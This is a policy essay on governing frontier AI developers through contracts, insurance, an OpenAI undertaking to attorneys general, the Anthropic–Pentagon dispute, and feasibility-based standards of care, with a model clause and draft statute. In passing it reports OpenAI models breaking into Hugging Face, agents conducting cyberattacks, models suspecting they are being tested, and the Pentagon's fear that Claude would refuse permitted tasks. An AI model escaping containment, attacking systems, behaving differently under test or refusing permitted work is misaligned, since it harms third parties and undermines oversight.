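Ordinary business customers have much less bargaining power. Under their standard business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic have generally supplied models "as is" and capped their liability at about a year's fees. Most of the safety duties in these terms fall on customers, who promise to follow the developer's usage policy. A large bank or hospital group could negotiate a warranty that the developer has completed the assessments described in its safety framework, and a right to see the results.

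Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services, so they could refuse to offer a model supplied without a risk assessment. They have also invested in some of the same developers and profit when those models sell. Investors can set similar conditions for funding, but most investment agreements are confidential.

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review major models before release. After first denying it, Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it had tried an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior review. Bing's users had no say in the arrangement, and both companies wanted the product to succeed.

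### Testing agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. As with the voluntary federal access scheme, access alone creates no duty to act on test results. The legal force of such agreements depends on their wording, and governments often use memorandums of understanding because they don't want to be bound.

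The British institute's loss of early access in September 2026 shows why the wording matters. A binding agreement with a minimum testing period would have given the institute grounds to object to the White House's reported request. The agreement would have helped less against a formal American order, because courts generally excuse a party that can't perform without breaking the law.

Contracts between developers and private testers may do more good, because these parties directly control the danger. Anthropic's agreement with the partner that built its faulty hacking exercises could have required one party to check every internet connection and the other to confirm the check before testing began. Such a term adds little burden, and a breach is easy to prove.

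### Liability insurance

An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to demand precautions. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning a company may take less care when someone else bears the loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect.

On this analysis, insurance can make companies more careful only if two conditions hold. First, something must already be making them too careless, such as assets too small to cover the harm, competition for market share, overconfidence or the hope of a government bailout. Second, the insurer must be able and willing to correct the problem by inspecting the company, charging more for risky conduct or refusing cover. The second condition depends on the type of company, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

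Trout concludes that insurance could lead frontier developers to take more care, especially against catastrophes that injure people other than their customers, but that this is unlikely without legislation. The article proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders. Developers in a mutual would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have a reason to insist that the others assess their risks. The proposal would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company.

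Trout also cites critics of this approach, who point to insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Underpricing is a worse problem for frontier AI, because insurers have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. Trout works for a company that insures AI products, but the company did not fund the research.

Nothing like this mutual exists in the market. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A few specialist insurers, such as Armilla, evaluate an AI system before covering it, but their policies mainly protect businesses against faulty AI products, so they give developers little reason to investigate catastrophic risks.

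### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

In an undertaking to a public authority, a company makes promises and the authority agrees in return not to use a legal power against it. This differs from an ordinary contract because the authority is not buying anything.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is registered, supervise charities and could have challenged the plan. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in exchange for no objection. Its main safety terms are:

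- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders".
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a separate contract must give it an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety and security actions.
- The committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
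- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation but can attend all its board meetings.

Delaware obtained similar promises on stockholders' interests and on halting releases, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) adds that OpenAI must give the state's attorney general advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

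The committee's power to halt a release goes further than California's SB 53, which only holds a developer to its own framework. But the committee has no duty to use that power, and the memorandum does not expressly require an assessment before release. The committee can hardly make a sensible decision without an assessment, but this is only a weak legal argument that OpenAI must conduct one.

The memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both parties agree in writing. Some of the arrangements it protects could end before it does. The nonprofit controls the corporation only while it holds a special class of shares, and the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. OpenAI must tell California at least 21 days before the nonprofit consents to a change of control. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum does not give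 the state an express veto over them.

Disputes under the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Its terms apply only to the parties, so someone injured by an OpenAI model could not rely on them. The memorandum specifies no penalty, but the attorney general could ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, and such an order suits a promise about governance better than damages would. The state also remains free to bring other cases, such as its November 2026 suit over cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

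Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. But the group found no public evidence of what the committee knew before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right of approval, so outsiders can't tell which decisions need the committee's consent. The company had promised to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but had not done so by September.

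### When the buyer wants fewer restrictions

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used its buying power to press for fewer restrictions. In July 2025 it signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and related documents. Many are heavily redacted, and The Intercept obtained them only by suing the government.

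Anthropic's usage policy for the department prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its model, Claude. The limits rested partly on what was in effect a risk assessment, in which the company's own testing led it to conclude that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

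In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Hegseth also said other suppliers had never raised such concerns. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours OpenAI reached an agreement with the department, and they later renegotiated some of its terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

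The government had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August the California court held the first designation unlawful. It found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and lacked a sound basis for calling it a risk. The court also accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

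On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation by two votes to one, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. The ruling lets the department bar contractors from using Claude in their department work, but does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

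On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably grant the request. Meanwhile, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was preparing to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

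The department has a reasonable argument that elected governments should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool, and that a supplier should not have a veto in wartime. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else. Designation also threatens the supplier's business with other defence contractors, which makes refusal much more expensive. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials warn that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards.

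Civilian procurement briefly moved in the same direction. GSA's first draft of a contract clause gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited models from refusing requests because of their developers' discretionary policies. GSA withdrew the broad licence in June after criticism from industry, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

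### A model clause

A customer with enough bargaining power could propose the following terms. "Release" here means making the model available to anyone outside the developer other than testers.

A contract can require an AI developer to assess a model's risks before release. Under such a clause, the developer must confirm in writing, before testing the model without its safeguards, that the test environment has no unapproved connection to outside systems. At least 30 days before release, it must give the customer and a reviewer a written assessment, made with reasonable care, of whether the model could materially contribute to any harm listed in the contract's schedule and whether its safeguards are sufficient. Both parties appoint the reviewer, and neither may dismiss the reviewer alone. The developer may not release the model until the reviewer confirms in writing that the assessment supports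 release. If the developer breaches the clause, the customer may seek a court order preventing release, end the contract and recover its fees, and claim an agreed sum equal to the estimated cost of commissioning the assessment itself. Anyone who suffers physical injury or property damage because of a breach may also enforce the clause.

Paragraph 1 of the clause covers containment during testing, but the clause does not require an assessment before the developer's staff start using the model for their own work. The term "reasonable care" leaves a court to decide which tests were necessary. Joint appointment reduces the reviewer's conflict of interest but does not remove it.

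Paragraph 4 works only if the customer is willing to delay a product it wants, and the customer may prefer to waive the breach and receive the model on time. A court would probably uphold the agreed sum because it reflects a real cost, but a sum tied to that cost would be too small to deter a leading developer.

Paragraph 5 avoids the privity problem, but an injured person would still have to prove that the breach caused the harm. It is also the first paragraph the developer's lawyers would try to delete, since it exposes the company to claims from an unlimited number of strangers. If it stayed in the signed contract, the parties could generally remove it later, as long as nobody had yet relied on it or sued. A developer that dislikes the whole clause can refuse to sign and sell to someone else.

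## How a standard of care based on feasibility would be written

A duty to assess risk with "reasonable care" leaves a court to decide afterwards which tests were necessary. Legislators could instead choose a feasibility standard, which would require a developer to take every possible precaution, even when the cost exceeds the benefit. Workplace, environmental and military law already contain versions of this standard, but "feasible" doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

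A standard based only on feasibility would determine how much effort a developer must make to reduce risk, but it would not stop the release of a frontier model that remained too dangerous after every available precaution. A statute would need a separate limit on risk to prevent such a release.

### The Hand formula

Learned Hand, the judge who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, later expressed the ordinary test of negligence as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947). The case concerned the barge *Anna C*, which broke loose in New York harbour in January 1944, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice that it was leaking. Hand held that the owner should have had an attendant aboard during working hours and so could not recover its whole loss.

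Hand called the probability of the accident P, the size of the loss L and the burden of the precaution B. Leaving out the precaution is careless if B is less than P multiplied by L. If a precaution only reduces the risk, leaving it out is careless if its burden is less than the part of the expected loss that it removes.

The formula discourages waste, since nobody has to spend two dollars to save one. But it gives a useful answer only if someone can estimate P, the probability of harm, and Hand himself put no figures into it.

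### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain

British workplace law weights the comparison towards safety. Employers must generally reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), brought after the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The Court of Appeal held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner also had to prove this, according to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary by a British advice charity. In an ordinary negligence case, the claimant has to prove carelessness.

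The courts have never said how large a disproportion has to be to count as gross. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, has rules of thumb that go back to a 1987 inquiry into a nuclear power station. For risks to workers, the cost can be up to three times the benefit before it becomes grossly disproportionate. For risks to the public, the factor is two if the risk is low and ten if it is high. HSE treats these as starting points and judges each case on its facts.

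The gross disproportion test is under review for the nuclear industry. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a report to the British prime minister, found the case law inconsistent. Lord Mance had called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording" in a Supreme Court judgment, and lawyers disagree about whether that remark is binding. The report recommended asking only whether a measure is proportionate. In March 2026 the UK government promised legislation to define proportionality, after a consultation to ensure the change would not reduce protection.

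### "Feasible" in American workplace law

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires limits on toxic substances that protect workers' health "to the extent feasible". Senators wanted to avoid a duty of absolute safety, which one warned could "close every business in this nation".

In the Benzene case (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that cut the permitted exposure to benzene from ten parts per million to one. The lead opinion held that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must first show that the existing exposure poses a significant risk. OSHA had assumed that no exposure was safe. As rough markers, the opinion described a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer as plainly not significant and a one-in-a-thousand chance as one that a reasonable person might well consider significant.

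A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers v. Donovan*, the Court considered limits on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease in mill workers. OSHA estimated that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million, and the industry argued that OSHA had to show that the benefits justified the cost. In its opinion, available on Justia, the Court rejected this argument because "feasible" means "capable of being done", and Congress had already placed workers' health above all considerations except those that would make protecting it unachievable. If a cost-benefit comparison favoured a limit of 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre, but 500 was feasible, OSHA had to choose 500. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), OSHRC, the commission that hears employers' appeals, read the ruling as excluding any weighing of costs and benefits, which it had previously required.

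*United Steelworkers v. Marshall* (1980), a federal appeals court decision on workplace lead exposure, explains what counts as feasible for an industry. OSHA may base a rule on methods that only the most advanced plants have managed to use, or that are still in development, if the industry can probably adopt them by the deadline. A rule can be economically feasible even if it drives some companies out of business, as long as it does not threaten the industry as a whole.

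Feasibility also protected the cotton industry. OSHA refused the union's request for a limit of 100 micrograms because the industry lacked the technology to meet it, and set limits of 200 for yarn manufacturing and 750 for weaving. The mills stayed open, but OSHA expected about 13% of yarn workers to have at least mild disease even at 200 micrograms.

### Best available techniques and the law of war

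EU environmental law bases its standards on the methods that work best across a sector. Under the Industrial Emissions Directive, a technique is "available" if companies in the sector can use it under economically and technically viable conditions, considering its costs and advantages. The "best" techniques are the most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. Officials, companies and environmental groups exchange data on what plants achieve, and the European Commission then adopts conclusions that national authorities use to set permit conditions. An authority can grant a plant a looser limit if the plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost of meeting the usual one disproportionate.

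The two approaches can operate together. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* leaves nuclear operators to balance the requirements of best available techniques (BAT) with the duty to keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). ALARP is another name for the British workplace standard.

The law of war applies a feasibility standard to decisions made quickly and with poor information. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians. Many states define "feasible" as practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. A commander may therefore consider the military disadvantage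 of waiting, and the equivalent for a developer would be the commercial cost of a late launch.

But under article 57, even an attacker who has taken every feasible precaution may not go ahead with an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

| Standard | When a precaution is due | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand formula | Its burden is less than the expected loss it averts | Counts equally with harm |
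| Reasonably practicable | Its cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit | Counts for less than harm |
| American workplace law | The industry can do it, once the risk is significant | Matters only if it threatens the industry |
| Best available techniques | It is among the most effective methods viable for the sector | Helps decide what is viable |
| Law of war | It is practically possible in the circumstances | Military cost is one of the circumstances |

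### A worked example

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 0.5% chance of causing a $10 billion harm. Extra testing would cost $40 million, and fixing the faults it found would reduce the chance to 0.3%. The expected loss would fall from $50 million to $30 million, a benefit of $20 million.

The Hand formula does not require the testing, because it costs $40 million and would reduce expected harm by $20 million. A British court that accepted a disproportion factor of three would require it, since the developer would have to spend up to three times the reduction in expected harm, or $60 million. A feasibility standard also requires it, because the developer has the money and knows how to run the tests.

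If testing would delay the release by a month, and the developer counts $300 million of lost revenue as a cost, the total rises to $340 million, or 17 times the benefit. Even a rule requiring precautions that cost up to ten times their benefit would no longer require the testing. The American workplace standard would still require it, unless such delays threatened the whole industry. But under a definition like the one in the law of war, the developer could argue that its commercial circumstances made the testing infeasible.

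The $300 million is probably too high. Under HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, production counts as lost only if the company can't recover it. An oil company that stops pumping for a month still has the oil, so it can count some extra operating costs and the interest on the delayed income, but not the income itself. If the developer's customers waited a month, interest at 10% a year would come to $2.5 million.

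The developer would reply that a newer model will replace this one within months, so a month's sales are lost permanently. That is often true, but the company's previous model stays on sale in the meantime. If a third of the $300 million in revenue is lost permanently and the developer saves $60 million in computing costs on those sales, it loses $40 million in profit. With the cost of the tests and the interest on the delayed sales, the total is about $82 million.

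| What the developer counts | Total cost | Cost divided by benefit | Hand formula | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | American feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing only | $40 million | 2 | Not due | Due | Due | Due |
| Testing and all delayed revenue | $340 million | 17 | Not due | Not due | Not due | Due |
| Testing and interest on delayed revenue | $42.5 million | 2.1 | Not due | Due | Due | Due |
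| Testing, interest and lost profit | $82 million | 4.1 | Not due | Not due | Due | Due |

The benefit is even less certain than the cost. HSE warns that the inputs to such calculations can vary by a factor of three or more. If the harm were three times the developer's estimate, the benefit of the testing would be $60 million, and even the Hand formula would require the developer to spend the $40 million. If the harm were a third of the estimate, the benefit would be under $7 million, and the developer would not have to do the testing even under a rule that multiplied the benefit by three.

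An example in HSE's checklist shows how much the required spending depends on the probability. An explosion at a chemical plant could kill 20 people and injure hundreds, but the estimated chance is one in 100,000 a year. Eliminating the risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth only £9,283 in 2003 prices, so with a factor of ten the company might have to spend about £93,000. Chemical engineers have records of how often valves and tanks fail, but developers have nothing comparable for AI catastrophes. If a developer put the chance of the $10 billion harm at one in a million, nobody could prove the estimate wrong, and the developer would owe at most $100,000 of precautions, even with a factor of ten.

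The best argument for a feasibility standard is that it doesn't depend on estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. A regulator can check whether a test exists and whether a developer could have run it far more easily than it can check such an estimate.

### A minimum and an upper limit

The drafter first has to decide which precautions a company must take regardless of cost. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a reason to ignore a statutory duty or run an intolerable risk. It allows a company to depart from recognised good practice only if the alternative is clearly at least as effective.

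For frontier models, the minimum could require a developer to check that the test environment is sealed, test the model for each listed danger without its safeguards, try to defeat the safeguards, and have an outsider review the results. The leading developers already do most of this, so few could credibly call it infeasible. Developers should check the test environment before the first dangerous test and complete the other steps before release.

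The upper limit is harder to write. In the worked example, the developer still has a 0.3% chance of causing a $10 billion harm after the extra testing. A legislature would have to decide whether that is acceptable, and no agreed figure exists for AI. For industrial risks, Britain's HSE treats a one-in-a-million annual risk of death to a member of the public as broadly acceptable.

Fingleton argues that the government should define tolerable risk for the nuclear industry, because this is a judgement about how society values an activity's benefits and dangers. Ministers agreed and promised an expert panel's findings by June 2026. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reports that the Centre for British Progress found that clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late. If defining tolerable risk is this slow for an industry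 with decades of data, an AI statute should probably begin with a limit in words. For example, it could ban release if the model could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon and its safeguards do not reliably prevent this.

The statute should also make clear that delaying, narrowing or cancelling a release can be a precaution. Otherwise developers may borrow an argument from Britain, where the Health and Safety Executive accepts that it can't reject a design if the essence of the business depends on it, though it calls such cases rare. A company that publishes its models' weights could argue that open release is the essence of its business.

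### Whose capacity counts

A statute could measure feasibility by what the individual developer, the industry as a whole or the leading company can do. Judging each developer by its own capacity would reward a company for hiring too few safety staff, though it seems fair to small companies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Office for Nuclear Regulation both ignore whether a company can afford a measure, and the latter holds all operators to the same standard whatever their size.

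A standard based on what the industry can do on average works well when there are hundreds of firms, as with cotton mills. With only a handful of frontier developers, two or three cautious or careless ones could change the average. A standard based on what the leading developer can do gives the most protection, but competitors may be unable to meet it where it depends on secret methods or special access to a government's classified tests.

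A workable standard would require a developer to do what a competent frontier developer could do with methods that are published or available on ordinary commercial terms. A method would count even if only one company used it, as long as others could obtain it. A small company could not use lack of money as a defence, but it could defend itself by showing that no qualified tester was available. Ruling out the financial defence would be less harsh if the statute covered only companies that can already pay to train a frontier model.

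### Which costs count

When a regulator decides what developers can feasibly do, it should count the cost of staff, computing power and outside testers, but not the cost of work the developer would have done anyway. In the cotton dust case, OSHA similarly thought that the industry's estimate of $543 million was too high, partly because it included the cost of meeting an existing limit and did not account for old machines that mills were replacing anyway.

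Revenue lost through delay is the most important item, as the worked example shows, and the simplest rule is to exclude it. A customer who switches to a rival still gets a model, so much of the developer's loss is the rival's gain. Companies also have less reason to fear losing customers by testing properly if everyone selling in the market has the same duty. The objection to excluding lost revenue is stronger when a foreign competitor is exempt, which is a reason to apply the duty to everyone who sells in the country, as the EU does.

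Delaying a release can also harm the public. A model that finds software flaws could help hospitals repair them before criminals exploit them. When a safety measure protects one group but endangers another, Britain's Health and Safety Executive sensibly subtracts the added danger from the benefit. An AI statute could likewise let developers count the safety benefits the public would lose through delay, but not lost sales.

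HSE also expects a company that pleads lost production to show that it could not have done the work during planned downtime. A developer could similarly start testing early versions during training, leaving less to do at the end. A developer that scheduled all its tests for the last week should not be able to plead the resulting delay.

### Proof, records and revision

The developer knows what it tested, what alternatives it considered and what they would have cost. It should therefore have to prove that a precaution was infeasible, as the mine owner did in *Edwards*. The cotton dust rule gave mills four years to install controls and similarly excused only those that could prove the controls infeasible. But a developer can't prove that every imaginable precaution was infeasible, so the regulator or claimant should first have to identify a specific measure and show that it was available and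 addressed a listed risk.

The developer should have to rely on a record it made before release. For each serious precaution it rejected, the record should give the reason, the estimated cost and who made the decision. It should also separate measurements from judgements and give ranges for uncertain figures, so that a reader can see whether a different assumption would change the decision. An explanation written after an accident would count for little, much as Costa Rica's later studies of its road did not make up for its failure to do an assessment before construction began.

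The list of required measures has to change as testing improves. EU authorities generally have four years to update permits after new conclusions on best available techniques, which is far too slow for AI. A review every six months, with emergency changes in between, would be more realistic.

Frequent revision can also raise costs without improving safety. Fingleton describes how the features of the newest nuclear plant become the expected standard for the next one, with no clear link to an increase in risk. In 2006 the regulator lowered its radiation targets because average doses had fallen, although risk estimates had barely changed. An AI regulator should add a measure only if there is evidence that it reduces a listed risk, and should remove measures that don't work.

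Models already in use need separate treatment. HSE accepts that an old plant may be more dangerous than a new one, because adding equipment later can cost much more. A developer can usually add a filter cheaply to a model on its own servers but can't add one to copies people have already downloaded, so its assessment before publishing the weights should allow for better attack methods in future.

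### A draft provision

With these choices, the core of a statute could read as follows:

1. Before testing a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, the developer must complete the containment measures in the schedule. Before release, it must complete the schedule's other minimum measures. Cost is no defence.
2. Before release, the developer must also take every other feasible precaution that would materially reduce a listed risk. Precautions include delaying, restricting or cancelling the release.
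3. A precaution is feasible if a competent developer of frontier models could carry it out using methods that are published or available on ordinary commercial terms. The developer's finances and any revenue lost through delay are irrelevant.
4. If a regulator or claimant identifies an available precaution that addresses a listed risk, the developer must prove that it took the precaution, that the precaution was infeasible, or that it would not have materially reduced the risk. To prove either of the last two, it must rely mainly on its written record from before release.
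5. The developer may not release the model if a listed risk would still exceed the limit in the schedule.
6. The regulator must review the schedule every six months and publish its evidence for each change. A new measure applies to models released at least three months after publication.

Paragraph 2 follows *Donovan* in not comparing costs with benefits, but the word "materially" excludes precautions that achieve almost nothing. Paragraph 5 serves the same purpose as the limit in article 57. The draft's only requirement for internal use is containment during dangerous tests. A legislature that wanted more could apply paragraphs 2 to 5 before a developer's staff start using the model for their own work.

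### What testing can now establish

A feasibility standard can require only tests that exist, and these are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model completes a simulated attack, the developer knows the model is capable of it. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools.

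Repeated testing helps with narrow questions. If a safeguard blocks all of 1,000 independent attempts, its true failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence, by the standard statistical rule of dividing three by the number of attempts. But if users made a million similar attempts, a failure rate of 0.3% would let 3,000 through. The estimate also holds only if the test attempts resemble real ones, and a determined attacker looks for methods the testers missed.

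Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models also often suspect they are being tested. A dangerous ability or habit could therefore go unnoticed before release.

No test directly measures the chance of a catastrophe. In the worked example, testing might show how often the model completes an attack and how often the safeguards stop it. To turn those results into the 0.5% or 0.3% probability, someone has to guess how many people would attempt an attack, how skilled they would be and how well their targets would respond. A court should treat such figures as judgements, even if the developer gives them to several decimal places.

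Developers can still act on an inconclusive result. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with additional safeguards. A statute could generally require developers to treat a model as capable of a listed harm if competent testing can't rule it out. The rule would need limits, since no test can completely rule anything out. It could apply only when the model passes most of the relevant tests, or when qualified testers disagree about what the results mean.

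### Objections to the standard

Developers will say that "feasible" is too vague to follow, a problem it shares with every general standard, including "reasonable care". A court may have to deal with this problem soon. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes California's November suit against OpenAI as a test of what safeguards are adequate. In Britain, most companies never have to calculate disproportion because they can follow published good practice, although HSE says that a practice can be universal in an industry and still not be good enough.

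Cautious companies treat published guidance as a set of commands, which can be wasteful. Fingleton describes a reactor design whose developer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Operators often found it easier to add a measure than to argue with the regulator. An AI regulator could reduce this waste by answering questions before release and publishing its answers. But it should not promise that following the guidance is always enough, since a new model may have a danger that the guidance doesn't cover.

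A more serious criticism is that a feasibility standard ignores benefits and so can require great expense for little gain. British conservation law, for example, leaves very little room for weighing costs. The developer of the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station has spent £700 million on protecting fish, and estimates that the measures will save up to 528 twaite shad and a few other fish each year, plus about one salmon every 12 years.

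In *Donovan*, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already weighed costs and benefits when it chose the word "feasible". That leaves the choice of standard to the legislature, but it doesn't show that feasibility is a wise choice. A feasibility standard is easiest to defend for risks that are very large, poorly understood and borne by people who don't share in the profits. The Hand formula would be adequate for a chatbot that occasionally gives bad cooking advice. The draft therefore applies only to listed catastrophic risks and to precautions that would materially reduce them. It would still sometimes require a test that costs more than it is worth, as in the worked example. Legislators who find that unacceptable could add a defence for precautions that cost more than ten times their benefit, but the defence would again depend on the developer's estimate of the probability of harm.

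Under the draft, every frontier developer has to run the minimum tests, whatever it believes about its model. A company can't plead ignorance of a published method, and the lack of a record counts against it. These rules address the remaining objection, that the standard rewards ignorance because a developer that never looks for a danger has nothing to fix. The objection would be true of a statute that copied the Benzene case and imposed no duty until someone had shown a significant risk.

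A developer might also benefit from ignorance by choosing not to research better tests. Inventing a better test makes it feasible for every developer, including the inventor, and may reveal dangers that delay the inventor's own product. The three-month delay in paragraph 6 gives companies time to adopt a new test, but it does not reward the inventor. A government could reward inventors by paying for research on testing or letting developers charge competitors a reasonable fee for their methods.

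## How commercial pressure affects what developers call feasible

Under any feasibility standard, the developer is the first to judge what it can do, often while competitors are about to release their own models. Commercial pressure can distort that judgement. It can leave less time and fewer staff for testing, so the developer knows less about its model, and it can make precautions seem less feasible than they are. It can also lower the standard set by industry custom, against which courts and regulators judge each firm.

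A remedy for one of these effects may do nothing about the others. A compulsory 30-day testing period, for example, gives testers time but doesn't stop the company from deciding that the safeguard they recommend is impractical.

### Less time for testing

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

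The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made testing more efficient. According to The Decoder, the framework it revised that month relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation is a good answer for fixed sets of questions, which a computer can run overnight, but a weaker one for dangers that people find by exploring a model for weeks.

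Developers have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a report on its safety tests about three weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it did not consider the model a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders can't tell whether the testing was late too.

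A deadline can lower the quality of tests. In a 2024 review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days past its own three-month limit. The extra days had allowed better testing, so the company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that some tests had omitted basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged the added risk to be minimal, but a test without those techniques can easily underestimate what a model can do.

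Some useful tests take longer than the time between model releases. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial that tested whether its models help people with biological work, and reported that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Whether a developer can wait for the results depends on its release schedule, which it sets with its rivals in mind.

### Estimates of what is possible

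Bias in a company's estimates is hard to observe directly. The best available evidence compares what developers called impractical with what they later did.

When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, it warned that its strongest planned safeguards might be impossible "without collective action". The reason was partly technical. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The reason was also partly competitive, because a developer that paused alone would fall behind. Anthropic gave both as reasons for giving up the same commitment, but only the first concerns what a developer is able to do, since a company can pause even if it loses its lead by doing so.

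Six months later, OpenAI did much of what a cautious outsider might have asked for earlier. After its models broke into Hugging Face, the company paused some work in which models could run code or reach the internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It isolated networks, slowed its testing and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. On 7 August it paused internal work on its next model, Astra, until stricter controls were in place. In *Path to Astra*, published in September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" threshold for hacking ability, which called for stronger safeguards.

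Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. Network isolation and monitoring already existed before August, so the breach mostly changed how much OpenAI was willing to spend. That can be rational, since a company that weighs costs against risks should spend more once it learns that a risk is greater than it thought. But it means that what a developer calls feasible before an accident may reflect its priorities rather than technical limits.

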